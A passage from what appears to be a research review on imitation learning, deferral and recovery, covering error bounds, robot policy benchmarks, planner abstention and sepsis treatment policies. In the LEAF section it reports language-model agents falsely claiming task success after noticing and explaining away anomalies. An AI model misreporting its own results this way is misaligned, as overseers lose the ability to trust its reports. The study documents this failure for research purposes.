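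The calculation is also valid only if the demonstrations are independent. A thousand recordings of one operator in one room over two days may contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, which would raise the limit to 5.8%. The thousand steps within one demonstration are even less independent, so they should not count as a thousand observations.

Filtering weakens the conclusion further. If the dataset keeps every completion but only 5% of deferrals, as in the earlier example, a limit of 0.3% in the data corresponds to a limit of about 5.7% for the expert. If the dataset keeps no deferrals, the count is zero whatever the expert did, so it provides no evidence. Using the count therefore requires knowing how the recordings were selected.

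### A few improvised actions

Some datasets contain a few cases in which the expert improvised. Suppose 97 of 100 recordings show the arm going straight to the table and 3 show a detour to the shelf. If the learner cannot tell the situations apart, a policy trained with squared loss will output the average, a movement 3% of the way towards the shelf that no operator ever made. A policy that outputs probabilities will give the detour 3%. If it always takes the most probable action, it will never go to the shelf. If it samples actions from these probabilities, it will go there 3% of the time, whether or not the bottle is on the table.

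A network that can see the table might learn to make the detour only when the table is empty, but three examples also fit many other rules. If a box was on the bench during all three detours, the box predicts the detour as well as the empty table does. This is the two-experts problem again, because an operator who reacts to boxes and one who reacts to empty tables would have produced the same data.

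The self-driving car that keeps braking because it has just braked also copied an action without its reason. Spencer and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in that case is too little data or too limited a network. Behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy if every relevant variable is recorded, every situation is represented and the amount of data is unlimited. But the cause of an improvised action often goes unrecorded, as with the colleague who calls out where the bottle is. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unrecorded cause can lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

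### How small errors accumulate

The argument so far concerns gaps in the record. Theorists have studied drift, the other route into unfamiliar situations, for longer. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the limit on the resulting cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

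$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $T$ is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations the expert meets.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each one. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. Now suppose instead that the first mistake takes the learner somewhere it has never seen, and that it does everything wrong from then on. The expected number of wrong steps is then

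$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9$$

since $1 - 0.999^t$ is the chance that the learner has gone wrong by step $t$. The bound allows up to $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If we double the length of the task to 200 steps, the expected number rises to 18.8, almost four times as many.

In the same example, the learner makes at least one mistake in 9.5% of runs. If it could recognise its first mistake and defer by stopping there, it would average fewer than 0.1 wrong steps per run but leave 9.5% of runs unfinished. It does not learn to do this from demonstrations that contain no mistakes.

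The bound makes no assumption about how the learner behaves outside the expert's usual situations, so it covers the worst case. But it assumes that $\epsilon$ covers everything the expert meets, and engineers usually estimate $\epsilon$ on held-out recordings, which have the same gaps as the training recordings. If 2% of real jobs start with an empty table but none of the recordings do, and the learner gets all 100 steps wrong in each such job, the estimate would leave out an average of 2 wrong steps per run.

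#### When the growth is slower

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so what matters is the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run. In the classic analysis this chance grows with the length of the run, and each disagreement can spoil all the steps that follow, which is where the two factors of $T$ come from. Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of any disagreement need not grow with length. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

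$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner is choosing from. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 14% of $R$, however long the run is. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

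The result requires the logarithmic loss, and the expert's policy must be one of the candidate policies. The learner must also share parameters across steps, as a single network does, because otherwise the number of candidates would grow with the length of the task. If no candidate matches the expert, the extra dependence on task length can return.

Foster and colleagues found in experiments that the shortfall did not grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but did grow for a small language model that had to close sets of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex policy.

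They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, learners that can question the expert do no better in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, find an advantage for questioning when the expert's effort is measured by the number of situations labelled and experts can recover easily from mistakes.

The theorem in this work depends on a strong coverage assumption. The demonstrations must be complete runs by the expert, with no removal of failures or runs in which the expert stopped, and the learner must later face the same task with the same mix of starting situations. The theorem suggests that drift is less of a problem than people thought, but it does not apply to a dataset filtered for success.

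Spencer and colleagues reach a similarly optimistic result by experiment. They trained policies by plain behaviour cloning on 25 expert runs for each of seven standard control tasks. On a pole-balancing task, the policy matched the expert's perfect score of 500, and on a simulated running robot it averaged 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. Among the simulated robots, a four-legged one fell furthest short of the expert, by about 20%, and its results varied widely. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the problems engineers see in real robots.

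Their theory distinguishes tasks partly by coverage. If the network can represent the expert's policy, enough data will bring the error close to zero. If it cannot, the outcome depends on whether the expert visits every situation the learner will reach. Suppose the learner is never more than $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in any situation. Plain cloning then does worse than the expert by at most order $TC\epsilon$, which grows only linearly with task length. For example, if the learner spends 10% of its time in a situation where experts spend 1%, $C$ must be at least 10. If experts never enter that situation, no finite $C$ exists and the quadratic bound applies again.

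#### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a more pessimistic result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The learner's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's situations, even when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. The lower bound contains the factor $1.05^T$, which is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, although the error stops growing once it reaches a ceiling.

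The proof uses another pair of experts who look alike in the data, but this time the systems they control also differ. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$ that the controller must keep near zero. At each step, $x$ becomes either $1.05x + u$ or $-1.05x + u$, where $u$ is the controller's action and 1.05 is an example growth factor. The experts hold $x$ at exactly zero, so a learner cannot infer the sign from their recordings. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves like $u = kx$, and whatever $k$ is, the error grows by at least 5% per step under one of the signs. At 5% per step, an initial error of 0.001 would reach about 0.13 after 100 steps.

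This simple system is unstable without control, but the main theorem uses a two-dimensional system that settles down if left alone. Sending no commands would keep that system stable but would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random commands led to less error over time than any of the learned policies.

The negative result covers any method that learns only from expert data, including methods that try to infer the expert's goals or that also know the cost of each action. It applies only if the resulting policy is smooth, doesn't depend on earlier steps, and has the same randomness, if any, in every situation. Some popular robot policies don't meet these conditions, for example because they commit to several actions at a time, and they did better in the simulations. But when the system is unstable without control, in some tasks no policy of any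 kind avoids exponential growth.

These findings are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues. A learner that chooses from a list of actions can match the expert exactly for a whole run, but one that outputs a continuous movement is nearly always slightly off, so it disagrees with the expert in almost every run. The exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments has continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

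Better coverage also solves this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's situations are spread out enough, for instance because random disturbances push the expert slightly off course. The learner then sees how to correct small deviations. This spread helps with drift near the expert's path, but small disturbances to the arm will not produce a recording of an empty table.

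### What pretraining could add

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that many modern learners are pretrained on large amounts of text or images, including examples of people stopping and asking for help, before they see the demonstrations. If pretraining has set the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the operator who stops at an empty table, the demonstrations will not change those odds. The learner will then probably stop, which is the right thing to do even though the demonstrations did not teach it.

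The theoretical results support part of this reply, because several of the limits weaken when the learner has knowledge from elsewhere. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew how the system responds could restrict itself to stable policies and avoid the exponential growth. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same kind of knowledge reduces the growth of the worst-case error from $T^2$ to at most $T^{3/2}$. But both results concern knowledge of how the world works, and the rare starting situations showed that a learner can have all of that knowledge and still not know what the expert would do. Pretraining would have to teach the learner when people think it right to stop, and these theorems do not show whether it does.

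Fine-tuning may also undo some of what pretraining provides. It pushes down the score for deferring most strongly when the pretrained model is inclined to defer. This usefully corrects over-deferral in recorded situations where the expert rightly carried on, but it may also make the model less likely to defer in situations where it was right to be cautious. How far the change spreads depends on the network and the amount of fine-tuning, so it can only be determined by experiment.

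Finally, general knowledge may not be specific enough to determine when a robot should defer. Most people would agree that a robot shouldn't grasp at an empty table, and a pretrained model may well have learned this. But searching the shelf and calling a supervisor are both sensible responses, and the right one depends on the workplace. Text from elsewhere is unlikely to contain that workplace's rule, so someone there would have to demonstrate it or write it down.

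## Evidence from robots

Experiments can test how far fine-tuning suppresses deferral outside the recorded situations. Robots are convenient for this because a researcher can put a simulated arm in the same scene hundreds of times and change one thing. Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks with recorded demonstrations.

Trials with an empty table test three abilities that are easy to confuse. The robot might hold still from the start. If it reaches out anyway, it might notice that its gripper has closed on nothing. It might then recover by looking for the bottle elsewhere or putting back whatever it knocked over. A robot can have one of these abilities without the others, but the usual success rate does not separate them, because a robot that waits and one that reaches for a missing bottle both deliver no bottles.

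### Starting without a task

Jang and colleagues tested whether VLA policies start moving when they have no task. They used ten LIBERO tasks that share one simulated kitchen, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a bowl on a plate. All ten are possible in every scene, so only the instruction determines which one the policy should do.

The experiment used 20 starting layouts from each of the ten tasks, 200 in all. Each layout was run under several instructions with the same object positions and random seeds, so any difference between those runs comes from the instruction. After every step, the simulator checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete. Non-starts were runs with no completed task, no contact and less than 5 cm of movement.

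Six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) from five model families each received an empty instruction in 200 runs. None held still in any run, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of their runs.

| Checkpoint | Success with the normal instruction | Completed some task with an empty instruction | Most common unrequested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on plate |
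| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on top of cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turning on the stove |

SmolVLA's gripper went to the stove first in 198 of the 200 runs and usually failed to do anything useful there, so its low figure is not a sign of caution. When the instruction was "do something", the gripper touched nothing in 153 runs, but it typically travelled about 42 cm in those runs.

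The standard LIBERO score would not have shown most of this, because it counts only the task for which the scene was set up. By that measure, the researchers' version of GR00T scored 6.5% with an empty instruction, and a reader could conclude from this that the robot hardly did anything.

The instruction affected which task the robot chose. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs, about as often as usual. But they never held still in 400 runs with impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed one of the ten kitchen tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of those runs. The researchers' version also completed some task in 63.5% of runs when the instruction named an object that was absent, such as a banana.

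These results all come from one simulated kitchen. The outcome in a given layout often changed with the random seed, so the rates are more informative than any single run.

### Three ways to keep the arm still

Blocking all movement until an instruction arrives would handle the empty instruction but not "do something" or the nonsense string "xxx". The six policies completed tasks about as often with those two as with no instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore tested three other remedies.

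#### A written rule

In one test, each instruction began with a sentence telling the robot to stay still unless it had a task. None of the six checkpoints held still in any run, and three completed more unrequested tasks than they had without the sentence. The sentence also lowered success on real instructions, from 75.5% to 1.0% for SmolVLA and from 92.0% to 80.0% for Evo-1. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of the task description.

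#### A gate on the first movement

These policies plan several movements at a time. Before the arm moves, the gate runs the policy twice with the same image and random seed, once with the actual instruction and once with an empty one. If the two plans are nearly the same, the instruction had little effect, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole run.

Two plans for the same instruction also differ somewhat by chance. To measure this variation, the researchers sampled ten plans in each of 50 scenes, then set the threshold so that 95% of the chance differences fell below it.

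With five checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of runs with an empty, neutral or nonsense instruction, and wrongly blocked no more than 5% of real instructions. But with $\pi_{0.5}$, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" runs. One task it often blocked was the one $\pi_{0.5}$ usually does without an instruction. This is a weakness in the idea itself, since a request for what the robot would have done anyway may not change the plan.

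The gate also works only at the beginning. For one GR00T checkpoint, 11.1% of pairs of plans for different real instructions fell within the threshold at the first step, but 94.6% did by step 75, so a gate applied that late would stop the robot during legitimate work. The researchers did not run the gate on impossible instructions, and any that changed the first plan enough would pass.

#### Examples of holding still

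The third remedy was the fine-tuning described earlier, which paired some empty, neutral or random instructions with a target of zero movement. Jang and colleagues trained three policies this way, each with a different random seed. For comparison, they trained another policy from the same starting point on the same demonstrations, without the replaced instructions.

The three policies completed no tasks in 1,800 runs with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, while the comparison policy completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of such runs. On real instructions, the three policies succeeded 91.5% to 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the comparison policy, so they showed no sign of deferring too often on familiar tasks.

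Keeping the arm in place was harder. The rate of non-starts varied with the input, from 87.5% to 100% for one seed, 25.0% to 81.0% for another and 1.0% to 57.0% for the third. The policies produced small movements that added up over 300 steps, so the arm drifted without touching anything.

The training carried over to new sentences that were not commands, such as "the sky is blue", but not to impossible commands. When the instruction named an absent object, all three policies started every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, slightly more often than the comparison policy.

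Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies learned to recognize non-task inputs by their surface features. In the training data, every hold-still sample had an instruction that did not look like a command, and every other sample had a command that the robot could carry out. A rule to hold still when the instruction does not sound like a command therefore fit the data as well as a rule to hold still when there is nothing the robot can do. Only a sample with an ordinary command and a missing object would have distinguished the two rules.

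### Carrying on with an invalid task

A robot that fails at an impossible task may look as if it has declined it. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tried to distinguish failing from declining. They edited LIBERO instructions to create 1,413 conflicts, in which the instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, gave the wrong location for an object, or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLA policies on each conflict from five starting layouts, and paired each run with one that had the same layout and the original instruction.

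All eight policies completed the original task less often when the instruction was invalid. The completion rate fell least for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 94.5% to 77.2%, and most for OpenVLA, from 78.7% to 22.5%.

To find out whether the failures were refusals, Hou and colleagues looked at pairs in which the policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. They measured how far the hand approached the original target in each run:

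$$\text{approach ratio} = \frac{\text{reduction in distance to the target, invalid instruction}}{\text{reduction in distance to the target, valid instruction}}$$

Each reduction is the starting distance minus the closest distance the hand reached, and the ratio is capped at 1. If the hand got 30 cm closer to a bowl in the valid run and 21 cm closer in the invalid run, the ratio is 0.7. An arm that held still would score 0. The eight policies averaged between 0.59 and 0.74, and their movements were only 13% to 37% smaller than in the valid runs. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence" because the robot keeps pursuing the task and then fails. The scores varied widely between runs, so some failures may have been closer to real disengagement.

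They also found that the first 20 movements closely resembled those of the valid run. This is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same position, so even a motionless arm would score well if the arm in the valid run had not moved far by then.

Adding a request to check the instruction's premises did not reliably help. With the request, one policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, had a completion rate 20.8 percentage points lower on invalid tasks, but its success rate on valid tasks also fell by 38.8 points. The request seems more likely to have disrupted the policy generally than to have made it better at recognising invalid tasks.

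Completing the original task can be the right choice, however. Suppose someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate when the only bowl is on the right. Many people would hand over the bowl and perhaps mention the error. The policies in the benchmark carry on, but whether they should depends on the kind of conflict and how serious a mistake would be.

### Planners that can decline in words

Some robots have a separate planner, a vision-language model that takes an image and writes out what the robot should do. Unlike a policy that outputs only movements, it can decline an instruction in words. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images from robotics datasets. The right response to every instruction was to abstain, which included asking for clarification.

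The researchers had a language model describe each image, used fixed rules to find something that would make an instruction unsuitable, and filled in sentence templates. Another language model then classified each response as a plan or an abstention. Its labels matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample of 200. The last column below combines the results for all six planners.

| Why the planner should abstain | Example | Abstention rate |
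|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 41.3% |
| The request depends on personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25.0% |
| The requirements contradict each other | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 23.7% |
| The robot lacks the ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 17.9% |
| The request leaves out too much | "Move that over there" | 12.0% |
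| The premise is false | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 11.6% |
| The action is physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 9.3% |
| Several objects fit the description | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several blocks | 2.6% |

The overall abstention rate ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5% of instructions. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting. The low rate for ambiguous objects is probably the least worrying, since any of the blocks might satisfy the instruction.

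In the default prompt, the planners were asked what they would do to complete the task, with no mention of declining. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to abstain, the abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the improvement may include a lot of over-deferral, because the test contained no instructions that the robot should have followed, and a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%.

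Even so, a written rule changed the planners' behaviour in the intended direction, but did not do so for Jang and colleagues' VLA policies. One plausible reason is that the planners keep their broad language abilities, while the VLA policies had trained on instructions that always led to movement. The two kinds of model also differ in size, output and training, so the comparison cannot show whether this is the reason.

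### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

Some problems become apparent only after the robot has started. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks around hidden traps that make the obvious approach fail, even if the robot repeats it more carefully. For example, a thin card lies flat on a board, so the gripper has to slide it to the edge before grasping it. A key turns in only one direction. An almost invisible lid covers a box, so cubes released above the box land on the lid.

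#### Policies trained on successful runs

The researchers fine-tuned four robot policies on 511 successful runs and tested them on 31 new versions of the tasks. Each policy solved 2 to 5 of the 31 (6.5% to 16.1%) on the first attempt and 2 to 7 within three attempts. In the failures the researchers inspected, a small error led to a situation from which the policy did not recover.

The training data probably included recoveries, because the successful runs came from language model agents that controlled the robot through software tools and often made mistakes and repaired them. Of the first-attempt successes by GPT-6 Astra, 87% included a repair, as did 68% of those by Claude Opus 5.5.

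The policies also did poorly on the versions they had trained on. The better of the two policies tested this way solved 11 of 62 on the first attempt. A policy that can rarely do a task under familiar conditions is not a clear test of recovery.

Xie and colleagues then tried adding failed runs to the training data for two of the policies. They attached "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction during training and always used the success label in the tests. They hoped the policies would learn from failures without imitating them. But the number of tasks solved within three attempts fell from 7 to 2 out of 31 for $\pi_{0.5}$ after 50,000 training steps, and from 6 to 1 for DM0.5-MEM, a policy that also uses earlier camera images. Results on the training versions also fell.

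This does not show that failures are useless as training data. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so the policies trained on fewer successful examples when failures were included. The labels also applied to whole runs, so they did not identify which movement was the mistake or what the robot should have done instead.

#### Agents that see the problem but misread it

The language model agents did much better than the fine-tuned policies. GPT-6 Astra solved 50.0% of the full set of 120 task versions on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. Xie and colleagues could also use the agents' written reasoning to distinguish noticing a failure from repairing it.

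The researchers restarted agents on tasks the agents had failed and varied how much information they gave them. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of runs when told only that the previous attempt had failed, and in 93% when told the hidden cause. GPT-6 Astra improved from 29% to 71%. Both agents could usually make the repair once they were told what was wrong. Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, reached only 61% even when told the cause, partly because it often fumbled the grasp.

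Agents also claimed success after noticing something odd. On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, they claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of their false claims, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 mentioned an anomaly in their reasoning and then explained it away. In one run with the invisible lid, the gripper stopped about 2 cm too high. Opus 5.5 recorded this in its notes and could have stopped there, but it took the lid for the floor of the box.

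Agents were also poor at restoring finished steps that their later movements had accidentally undone. They recovered all the lost progress in at most about a third of attempts, and they tended not to check a step again once they considered it done.

#### Recovery from imposed failures

Other tests measure recovery without testing whether the robot notices a failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), for example, starts policies in stored failure states, so it doesn't measure whether a robot gets into trouble and realises it.

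*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports a similar test on a real robot, with a policy trained on 600 demonstrations. The researchers shifted the gripper or the target object, and an added module chose a familiar milestone for the robot to head towards. The robot completed the task in 61.1% of 90 trials, more often than the policy alone did. Tuning the module on 35 sets of real recovery examples had raised the figure from 55.6%, a difference of five trials that could easily be chance.

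### Missing demonstrations and rival explanations

A lack of examples of stopping and recovering could explain all these failures, but most of them could also have other causes. Only Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment isolates missing examples as a cause. Their policies differed from the comparison policy only in whether some training samples showed the arm holding still, and adding those samples cut unrequested completions from more than 60% to zero. The result establishes this cause only for that policy in that kitchen, when the inputs were empty, neutral or nonsense.

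The experiment does not establish that missing examples also explain the policy's failures when an object is absent. The training data had no hold-still examples for that case either, but the policy might instead be unable to tell whether a banana is in the scene. Researchers could test this by adding samples that pair an ordinary command with a scene that lacks the object.

#### Weak language grounding

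A policy has weak language grounding if it does not reliably connect words to what it sees. A policy that ignored language completely would start with or without an instruction. Jang and colleagues rule out that the two GR00T checkpoints ignored language completely, because they followed the instruction for another task in more than 90% of runs.

However, those instructions were familiar from training. A policy can tell ten familiar sentences apart without understanding "eat" or checking whether a banana is present. If it treats an unfamiliar sentence as the closest familiar one, it will respond to "eat the cream cheese" by doing an ordinary kitchen task. Weak language grounding therefore explains the results on impossible instructions about as well as missing demonstrations do.

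Hou and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. Their edited instructions were unfamiliar as well as invalid, and they did not compare these with unfamiliar but valid instructions, so some of the drop in completions may reflect confusion about the wording.

#### Overfitting to the simulator

Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation for the robot that grasps at a missing bottle. They note that LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so a policy can do well by memorising layouts and movements. For LIBERO-PRO, they changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, and ran three policies 50 times per task. The policies nearly always failed when the objects were in new positions. On one group of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never did.

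The trials with moved objects help separate the explanations. When the bottle is a short distance from its usual place, the right response is an ordinary grasp, so missing examples of deferral cannot explain the failure. A memorised movement towards the usual place explains it well, and also explains why the arm goes there when the bottle is gone. The empty-table result is therefore not good evidence that the policy specifically needed demonstrations of stopping, because it may have needed more varied demonstrations of grasping. A better test would be to train a policy on many bottle positions, check that it can find the bottle, and only then take the bottle away.

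Memorisation also helps to explain why two findings seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy moved almost exactly as usual when they replaced its instruction with nonsense such as "fdsgfdsgsd", whereas Jang and colleagues found that instructions determined which task the robot did. In Zhou's bottle scenes, the layout alone identifies the task, so a policy can do well in training without using the instruction. In Jang's shared kitchen, the policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

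#### Evidence on planners and recovery

Yeke and colleagues' planners write text instead of copying robot movements, so the removal of motionless steps from robot recordings cannot directly explain why the planners rarely abstained. The default prompt is a more obvious possible cause, because the results changed considerably with a different prompt.

The cleanest test of whether recovery data helps would compare two policies trained on equal amounts of data, one with recoveries and one without. *LEAF* does not include that comparison, and its experiment with labelled failures also changed the number of successes in the training data. Some evidence suggests that a robot can also recover more often without any demonstrations of recovery. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small failure predictor trained only on whether the policy's own runs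 succeeded. On one benchmark, all twelve tested versions of the method did better than the policy alone.

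## Evidence from clinical decision support

Most robot demonstrations end in success because people filtered out the failures, but hospital records also include patients who died. Researchers can therefore train a model to choose treatments that patients survived, instead of copying what doctors usually did. They do this with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only past records to search for the policy with the highest total reward. This method also handles rare situations badly, but its mistakes tend to be the opposite of those made by behaviour cloning.

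### Sepsis policies that preferred rare treatments

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the doses they give vary widely. In the late 2010s, sepsis treatment became a popular test case for reinforcement learning. The treatment policies learned then are now outdated, but other researchers could check them closely because the patient data and much of the code were available.

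Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour intervals. They sorted the doses of each of two treatments into five levels, the lowest being zero, so the learner had 25 actions to choose from. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

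The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively, and many die anyway because they are so ill. The records therefore link aggressive treatment with death, but contain almost no very sick patients who received minimal treatment. As a result, the algorithm rated this nearly untried option above treatments with known poor results.

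The policy recommended withholding treatment because it had too little data on patients who went untreated. Someone who saw only the recommendations might mistake them for the judgment doctors sometimes make that treatment would not help a dying patient.

In a second experiment, the learner could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended this noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only action it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options. A learner that has no way to call a doctor could make the same kind of mistake, since it can respond to a patient in trouble only by recommending a treatment.

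#### Six patients

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, was a prominent system of this kind. Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it from the published code using 20,090 intensive-care admissions (*Trajectory Inspection*, 2020). The system sorts patients' conditions into 750 groups, or states, and recommends one action for each.

One of these states, which describes patients with mostly normal measurements, occurred 632 times in the training data. The doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was to give only 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid plus a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen only 6 times. One patient in this state was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors were gently removing fluid, and the recommended treatment would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

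All six patients who received the rare treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the common one (92%). This is very weak evidence that the rare treatment is better, because if its true survival rate were also 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The formula used earlier for demonstrations without a deferral gives an upper limit on the death rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/6}$, or 39%.

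Other states were similar. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. On average, doctors had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. The doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

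#### Why reward pulls a learner towards rare actions

Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times doctors took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be the estimated outcome of that action. A pure imitator that must choose one action picks the one with the largest $n$. A reward-seeking learner picks the one with the largest $\hat{Q}$, regardless of $n$. The error in an average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is about five times as large for an action taken 6 times as for one taken 150 times.

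When a learner picks the action with the highest estimated average outcome, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, and the estimates for rare actions vary most by chance. Suppose a common treatment has a true survival rate of 90% and 150 patients have received it. Ten rare treatments each have a true survival rate of 80%, and six patients have received each one. The chance that all six patients survived on at least one of the ten is $1-(1-0.8^6)^{10}$, or 95%. Some patients on the common treatment will almost certainly have died, so the learner will usually choose a worse treatment.

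Data from more patients would reduce this error but would not remove confounding. Doctors may give an unusual treatment to patients who differ from others in ways the data do not record, and the learner will attribute any resulting difference in outcomes to the treatment.

The tendency to choose rare actions explains why one policy undertreated patients and the other overtreated them. Doctors rarely leave the sickest patients untreated or give large doses to patients who are recovering. A policy that imitated doctors would have correctly followed their usual practice in both cases, but it would also follow that practice in cases where a few doctors had a good reason not to.

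### Patients in comfort care

The AI Clinician's data left out patients who had probably moved to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. The rule that Ji and colleagues reproduced excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer on them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. The exclusion makes sense because a model trained on these patients might treat stopping vasopressors as the cause of their deaths.

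It also removes many of the cases in which doctors decided to stop. In the earlier notation, $k_d$ is close to zero for this kind of deferral. A learner can learn from the remaining patients how doctors reduce vasopressors during recovery, but it has few examples of doctors stopping because further treatment would be futile.

The rule misses patients who die later. Ji and colleagues describe one such patient, a man with advanced lung cancer who stayed in the data. Twelve days after his record in the dataset ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died shortly afterwards. The researchers used the learned model to simulate five courses of treatment from his starting condition, and he survived in all five. The model had no information about the cancer. Its reward also counted only survival, so it could not represent a decision to put the patient's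 comfort first.

A default in the code makes the system's advice even harder to interpret. If doctors had not taken any single action at least five times in a state, the system defaulted to "no treatment". A doctor would therefore see the same output whether the data supported withholding treatment or were too few to support any recommendation.

### The reply from the AI Clinician's developers

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) had already told an earlier group of critics that they deliberately limited the system to treatments that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to advise on real patients.

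This is compatible with what Ji and colleagues found. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the recommended action was one that doctors took no more than 5% of the time. The filter, at least in the replication, removed only actions taken fewer than five times in a state, so it kept an action taken six times, even though six patients are far too few to estimate a survival rate.

Komorowski and colleagues also objected to treating doctors' habits as the gold standard, because an algorithm might identify a good treatment pattern that is still uncommon. This is the best argument for using reward, since an algorithm that only imitates doctors could never find such a pattern. But six patients are too few to tell whether a treatment is better or its results were due to chance, so someone would need to test the recommendation in a trial.

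Komorowski and colleagues also objected that the critics' data included only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They pointed out that some of the hardest decisions in medicine are about whether to start a treatment, so the data need to include people who never received it. The same reasoning applies to decisions about when to stop a treatment, so leaving out patients in comfort care is also a concern.

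### Testing a policy on old records

Researchers cannot try an unproven policy on patients, so they estimate how well it would have done using old records. A common method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

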